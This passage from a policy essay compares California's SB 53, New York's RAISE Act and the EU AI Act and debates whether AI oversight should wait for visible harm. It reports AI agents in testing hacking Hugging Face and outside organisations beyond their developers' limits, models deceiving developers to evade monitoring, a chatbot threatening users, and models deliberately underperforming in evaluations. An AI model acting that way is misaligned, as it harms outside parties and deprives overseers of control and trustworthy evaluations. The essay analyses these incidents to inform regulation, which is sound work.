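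Hochul and the legislature then replaced the text. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, copies most of California's definitions and thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it was not in force during the incidents of 2026.

New York's version is stricter in a few places. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, highlights the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing a formal finding. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services reject a developer's preferred schedule for reporting on internal use. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

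A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a "disclosure statement". The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not the model's hazards, so the requirement is only superficially similar to the filing duties for drugs and securities.

### The European Union's duties

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one because the success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had drawn wide attention to such models, not because of an accident.

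Since 2 August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

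Providers must give notice within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of when they can reasonably expect it to, according to SAIG's compliance guide. Companies usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the Commission can learn of a model before it is finished. Neither of the two American laws requires companies to give officials such early notice of a particular model. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or by demonstrating that they have an equally good alternative.

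For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Its powers began on 2 August 2026, which made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Officials can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When enforcement began, they had 36 people to evaluate models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's timetable, reproduced in Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

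| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ for systemic risk |
| Notice of a new model before release | None | None | To the Commission, within two weeks |
| Report to the public | By the day of release | By the day of release | Summary of training data |
| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally quarterly | The same, on a schedule the state accepts | Risk assessment must cover development |
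| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast doubt on the American threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

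If so, a company could release one of the most capable models in the world without California requiring a release report on it. A company that had never trained a model above the compute threshold would not count as a frontier developer. Both states count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so whether a model is covered depends partly on how its developer calculates the total, which outsiders cannot easily check.

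Newsom had warned in his veto that size was a poor guide to danger, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold. California has a procedure for revising it. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, though the legislature would still have to adopt them. The EU's lower threshold catches more models, and the Commission can also designate a model based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*). The British Parliament's fixed speed limits of 1865 had the same weakness as the American threshold.

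### Which harms have appeared

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Some of the dangers listed in SB 53 have already occurred. AI agents have carried out hacking without meaningful human direction, and they acted outside the limits their developers had set, which is a limited form of loss of control. Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with expert-level help from a frontier model. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. No AI incident is known to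 have come near that many casualties, and none has been shown to have caused that much damage.

The break-in was a warning shot, an incident that reveals a larger danger. It also fits most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because it was sudden and revealed a possible future harm. But the immediate victim was a company, not a town or a group of patients, so there were no bereaved families to write to the president as there were in 1937.

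It is doubtful that the incident reporting rules would have covered it. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue the July case either way. California's law was meant to reveal dangers early, but it may leave out an obvious early sign of danger.

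Europe has a similar problem. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers of the most powerful models to assess risks that stem from development. The Commission now faces the question of whether the act covers agents that escape from a test. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The duty to report serious incidents had by then applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring it.

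### What Congress had before it in July

When the break-in happened in July 2026, there was no federal law on frontier models, but several had been proposed. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act a few weeks before the break-in, on 25 June 2026. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

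The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. The bill includes risk-management frameworks, published descriptions of models, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would apply to companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development, which avoids some of the problems with counting computing operations.

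The bill appeared in the same month as the break-in, but its ideas were older. California already required frameworks and incident reports, and New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced on 15 May, concerned independent verification. A tiered national scheme with five original cosponsors is also unlikely to have been written in a few days.

| Date | Proposal | What it would require | Relation to the break-in |
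| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Federal testing of advanced models | Before |
| 15 May 2026 | New York verification bill | Outside checks on compliance | Before |
| 25 June 2026 | AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports within seven days | Before |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | Same month |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Proof of reasonable precautions | After |
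| November 2026 | Amodei's plan | Limits on training and internal use | After |

### What changed afterwards

The incident and a series of public warnings from the industry brought AI safety to the top of the news in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that neither party had united behind a plan, that Trump called the issue a "hoax", and that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

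The proposals became stronger. Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They also considered a way to block unsafe models, which would move the law from disclosure toward pre-market approval. The Democrat Ted Lieu urged support for the bill he was sponsoring with Moran, which would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. SB 1047 had contained a version of the kill switch two years earlier.

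None of this became law that month. Opponents blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. In late September the companies instead accepted a voluntary accord, which they can still abandon.

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. That is close to the 60-day wait Congress imposed on new drugs in 1938, but it would begin before internal deployment rather than before sale. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", and Anthropic would have a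 strong interest in the details of any such law.

The ideas that the 2026 incidents most likely added to the debate are the power over training and the wait before internal use. Older proposals mostly covered releases and reports after something had gone wrong. Agents that cause damage during testing are a reason to regulate earlier. Regulating models before release was not entirely new, though, since under SB 53 companies already had to explain how they managed the risks of internal use.

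In 2026 California also adopted SB 813, a modest law that sets up a voluntary system for independent organisations to assess AI models. Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, cited that week's warnings about AI agents in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the idea came from the expert report of 2025. Here too, a recent alarm helped a proposal that already existed.

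### The position in December 2026

Governments have used existing powers faster than they have created new ones. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on that claim. New York's 2004 suit over paroxetine ended in a settlement that opened up the company's trial results, which suggests that such a case can lead to disclosure even without a verdict.

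By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the federal proposals. It is too soon to say the break-in failed as a focusing event, since the drug law of 1938 and the pathogen law of 2002 each passed about eight months after the events that prompted them. Both laws, however, had much wider support in Congress than the AI proposals. The problem was widely recognised and several drafts were ready, but the president and the Speaker had spent the autumn arguing against new rules.

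A federal law might also weaken some of the duties adopted before the harm. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and it has lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats as a result. If Congress passed it in that form, a bill promoted as a response to the incidents of 2026 could suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which two states had adopted before those incidents.

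## Should AI oversight wait for visible harm?

Hardly anyone in the AI debate wants governments to learn nothing about AI until a disaster happens. The best-known case for patience is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help however AI turns out. They reject licences for building or distributing powerful models. Their disagreement with people who want stricter rules is therefore mostly about pre-market approval.

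### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly. Before a new ability has much effect on work, companies have to build products around it, reorganise jobs and satisfy regulators. They also expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it a bigger job. On this view, institutions have time to adapt as harms appear.

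They also doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developer's intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They argue that a government that restricts people because of such a disputed belief lacks a justification its opponents could be expected to accept.

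Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would put the defence against fraudulent email in email filters and browsers, because a marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive message. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model an attacker used. A licensing system relies on a single barrier, which fails once somebody leaks a model or learns to train one cheaply.

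Slow adoption does not protect anyone from an attacker, who can use a new model on the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, so their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and that these tools became a core part of defence although anyone could download them. But they admit that teenagers knocked major websites offline in the early days of the internet, that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended now, and that the American government has done little to build resilience. This is a serious weakness in their case, because a policy of resilience first means waiting for harm if governments also refuse to pay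 for defences beforehand.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary", and in need of stronger justification, if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. This reasoning suits misuse, because a company that sells a general tool is not directly responsible for a buyer's crime. It does not suit the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents did the damage while the company was testing them. No customer had adopted the agents, so slow adoption protected nobody, and a rule about testing would have fallen on the company responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage in this case was limited and that better security was the remedy, but that gives no reason to leave the safety of such tests to the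 companies.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Its author nevertheless thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down would weaken the West's defences while its adversaries sped up. People who agree that AI is abnormal may therefore still disagree about whether it should require approval.

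### Fixing on the wrong hazard

A further reason to wait is that early rules may guard against the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) treats it as obvious that AI is risky and focuses on where the risk attaches and whether a given rule targets that point. Reactor rules, for example, concentrated on a large pipe break, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve.

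Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a case of restricting the wrong thing. The American government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide, so it imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Categories in AI law could also cover the wrong things. A law that treats all of insurance as "high-risk", for example, would cover software that merely reads scanned forms as well as software that decides claims.

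The force of this objection depends on the kind of rule. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and his co-authors accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, since a mistaken ban keeps useful products off the market. Requiring companies to register their models, if it turned out to be a mistake, would create unnecessary paperwork for some of them.

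They use this argument to defend thresholds based on computing power, but it only addresses the complaint that such thresholds cover too many models. Jared Kaplan's figures on Claude suggest that the American threshold may cover too few.

### Evidence that nobody has to produce

Casper and colleagues also argue that if officials know too little about AI's risks, that is a reason to make developers produce the information. Those who insist on strong evidence before any regulation may be blocking the rules that would produce that evidence.

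AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help a plaintiff in court. Unless firms have a duty to record such concerns, careful lawyers will advise them not to.

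Casper and colleagues propose 15 policy goals. Developers would have to register their most powerful models, even unreleased ones, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents. Officials would see the full documents and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's precautions with another's. In February 2025, they counted most of the 15 goals as fully met in the EU and only one in the United States, the creation of a government AI institute. California and New York have since adopted several of the goals.

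Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. The quotations they set side by side sound alike, but someone who asks for evidence may sincerely want it, and they themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for it as one group.

Older disclosure laws support acting before harm is visible, with a qualification. The 1938 filing duty let Frances Kelsey demand better evidence on thalidomide before anyone had told her that it caused birth defects. The chemicals law of 1976 worked much less well because it did not require manufacturers to test anything. A law that makes companies reveal only what they already know favours those that avoid finding out. For AI, requiring an assessment therefore matters at least as much as requiring its publication. Process rules are also cheap partly because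 governments can leave them unenforced, as the FDA did for years with overdue trial results.

### Harm without victims

In 1937 and 1962 campaigners could point to poisoned or injured children and to the drug that had harmed them. Harm from a company's internal deployment of AI might leave no such evidence. A company's own model could weaken its security, corrupt its research or help train a more dangerous successor. There would be no customers to complain and possibly no victims until much later, and even insiders might disagree about the cause. To regulate internal deployment, legislators would have to act without the visible suffering that such laws may depend on.

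That argument is too strong, because a scandal can take the place of a disaster when people learn that a company or agency hid what it knew about a danger. Hidden trial results harmed patients whom nobody could name, yet the concealment led to New York's suit over paroxetine and helped bring about a federal duty to report results. The secret letter on the Fermi reactor had a similar effect in 1956, ten years before any accident there.

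New York exposed unpublished drug trials using an internal company document, and Turner's team did so using the FDA's trial files. Nobody outside Microsoft had a comparable record of Bing Chat, and Microsoft's silence never became a scandal. A developer's internal use of AI is closer to the Bing Chat case. Registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection would create a record that an investigator could use later, even if the public never read it. The trial cases also show that this route is slow, since Simes had measured the effect of unpublished trials 21 years before Congress required results to be reported.

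### Harm that leaves no second chance

After a steamboat exploded, owners and inspectors could apply what they learned to other steamboats. An AI system that escaped control and could not be stopped, or one that helped someone release a catastrophic pathogen, might leave nobody able to pass a better law. People who fear this think that even a small chance of it outweighs the burdens of acting early.

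Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has shown the chance to be above zero. Reactor safety began in a similar position, since Edward Teller's committee required safety analysis without any accidents to study. However, its members could calculate the radiation dose a neighbour might receive, and no equivalent calculation exists for loss of control of AI. The comparison is a better argument for making developers analyse the worst case in writing than for any particular limit on what they build.

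Some advocates of early rules go further and argue that past disasters are a poor guide to AI politics. A poisonous medicine did not threaten the senators who voted on drug laws, they reason, whereas uncontrolled AI would threaten everybody, including heads of government. Once leaders understood that, they would treat AI like the prospect of war and act without waiting for a disaster.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, but they support only part of this claim. Governments grasped the danger early, and after 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they then built thousands of warheads. They agreed to a hotline between Moscow and Washington and a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. According to The Option Space, those two narrow measures laid the groundwork for the wider arms treaties of 1968 and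 1972. Leaders who understand a shared danger may still fear their rivals more, and in this case they seem to have needed a near miss before they could agree on even these measures.

### Counting on a warning shot

Some people in AI safety openly hope for a warning shot. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, who had been director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

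Other campaigners, including some who want to pause AI development, think it is callous and mistaken to hope for a warning shot. In their view, an event works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Suppose an AI system that ran intensive-care equipment caused several thousand deaths in many hospitals. The first reports might blame power failures, a faulty update or sabotage. By the time investigators found the real cause, most of the public would have settled on another explanation or stopped paying attention. Campaigners would have to explain the danger beforehand, and hoping for a warning shot tempts them to skip this work.

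The drug cases partly support this. The ginger poisoning of 1930 did not change the drug law, although its cause was known. In 1937, reformers were ready to explain why the old law had not stopped the elixir. A pandemic started with AI's help could be much harder to explain, because scientists might never establish where the pathogen came from, let alone which software its maker used. It could also increase demand for AI, since governments would want help with vaccines.

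The Option Space compares several earlier crises to find out when a shock leads to an international agreement. It names five conditions, which the table applies to three of the paper's cases and to the events of July 2026.

| Condition | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | COVID-19 | Hugging Face break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A body able to act | International Atomic Energy Agency | UN Environment Programme | World Health Organization, with no power to enforce | None comparable |
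| A clear cause | A Soviet reactor | Industrial gases, after years of dispute | Origin disputed | OpenAI's agents |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | A risk to everyone | Worldwide | Mainly one company's systems |
| Favourable politics | Foreign pressure and new Soviet openness | Support from the US government and DuPont | Rivalry between the US and China | American leaders divided |
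| A ready solution | Voluntary guidelines | Substitute chemicals | Vaccines, but no agreed treaty | Drafts of national laws |
| Agreement | Two conventions in five months | Montreal Protocol in two years | Pandemic Agreement after more than three years, without the US | None |

The COVID-19 column shows that a bigger shock does not necessarily produce a stronger agreement. The pandemic killed millions, yet the treaty that followed has no direct means of enforcement. However, The Option Space admits that its conditions overlap, and they concern treaties. A national disclosure law can pass without cross-border harm, as the 1938 drug act did.

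Chatham House, a London policy institute, reached similar conclusions from different cases when it examined how governments can prepare for an AI crisis. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments mostly gave new work to existing institutions. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is closer to the break-in at Hugging Face. The malicious program locked more than 200,000 computers in about a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to very little international regulation because no international body had authority over the problem. Chatham House expects narrow, technical crises to be easier to deal with than general disruption because experts whom people already trust would handle them. It also thinks a major disruption will probably be needed to break the deadlock over global AI rules. The laws in California and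 New York do not contradict that, because they did not need any other government's agreement.

### Eight months in 1938 and eight months now

The strongest practical objection to waiting is that even a quick legislature may take longer to respond than AI takes to change. Comparing the historical delays with a measure of AI progress can give a sense of the difference.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, animations and product designs. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By the summer of 2026 the leading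 score had risen from 4.2 to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a leading score of 41.3 percent.

Suppose that a serious AI disaster had happened in October 2025 and that legislators had responded at the speed of an earlier case.

| Earlier response | Months | The law would arrive in | Best score around then |
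| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chernobyl conventions | 5 | March 2026 | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Drug act of 1938, pathogen act of 2002 | 8 | June 2026 | 4.2% to 15.8% |
| Drug amendments of 1962 | 10 | August 2026 | 15.8% |
| Emergency plans after Three Mile Island | 17 | March 2027 | Not yet known, 41.3% in November 2026 |
| Trial results law of 2007 | 40 | February 2029 | Not yet known |
| Securities Act of 1933 | 43 | May 2029 | Not yet known |
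| West German medicines act | 177 | July 2040 | Not yet known |

If legislators moved as fast as they did in 1938, one of the quickest American cases, the best score could have risen about sixfold between the event and the law. At the 1933 pace, they would still be more than two years from passing a law.

The comparison does not measure danger. The index covers paid freelance work, and it leaves out jobs that involve dealing with people and much of the software work closest to hacking. An agent's ability to design a ring to a client's satisfaction does not show that it can break into a power station. The score also does not measure how many clients have switched to AI, so it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption.

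Some of the rise reflects better testing conditions. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work, which it found improved results. It budgeted $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. These better conditions matter less for oversight than for a scientific comparison, because an attacker or a company can also give a model time, money and tools.

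The delays also make legislators look faster than they are, because they include only disasters that led to a law and leave out those like the ginger poisoning. The starting date is arbitrary too. If the count starts at the break-in of July 2026, a response at the pace of 1938 would arrive in March 2027, so Congress could still match it.

The table also does not show that an earlier law would have been better. Legislators writing in October 2025 would have seen agents that failed on more than 97 percent of ordinary freelance jobs, and they could easily have chosen definitions that were out of date within a year. Fast progress is therefore as strong a reason to write rules that officials can change as it is to act early.

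### Disclosure first, with drafts in reserve

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the capacity to regulate AI before deciding how far to regulate it. Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release and use definitions that an agency can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect most of the cost to fall on taxpayers and the burden on AI companies to be negligible. Casper and colleagues recommend many of the same measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept several of them.

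The agreement does not extend to what an official may do after reading something alarming. Without the power to approve releases, the government can ask a company to hold back, or it can improvise. It did something like improvising in 2026, when the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after release over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that approval powers would keep expanding, but a government that can stop a release without a clear statute should worry them at least as much. The 1938 drug act offers a more restrained model, with listed grounds for refusal, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court.

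A government that does not want such a power now could still draft it, and Chatham House recommends frameworks that governments negotiate in advance and activate in a crisis. Romano warns that hurried legislators may use a draft on a problem it was not designed for. Drafters could reduce that risk by stating which kind of incident each clause is meant to prevent, so that legislators can drop the clauses that do not fit.

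Duties can also change on a schedule, as with Romano's expiry dates, or in response to evidence. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol designed it to grow stricter over time, an approach that The Option Space calls "start-and-strengthen". Under banking rules adopted after 2008, a bank automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital once its score for importance to the financial system passes a set threshold. An AI law could similarly require a short public report in ordinary cases, and a waiting period or outside review for any model that passed a test of hacking ability.

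A legal threshold would then be only as reliable as its test. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI judge to grade freelance projects, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones, so a threshold based on its scores would have tightened the rules too soon. A threshold can also tighten them too late, because AI systems sometimes deliberately underperform during evaluations. The agency in charge would need its own skilled testers and the authority to replace a test that had stopped working.
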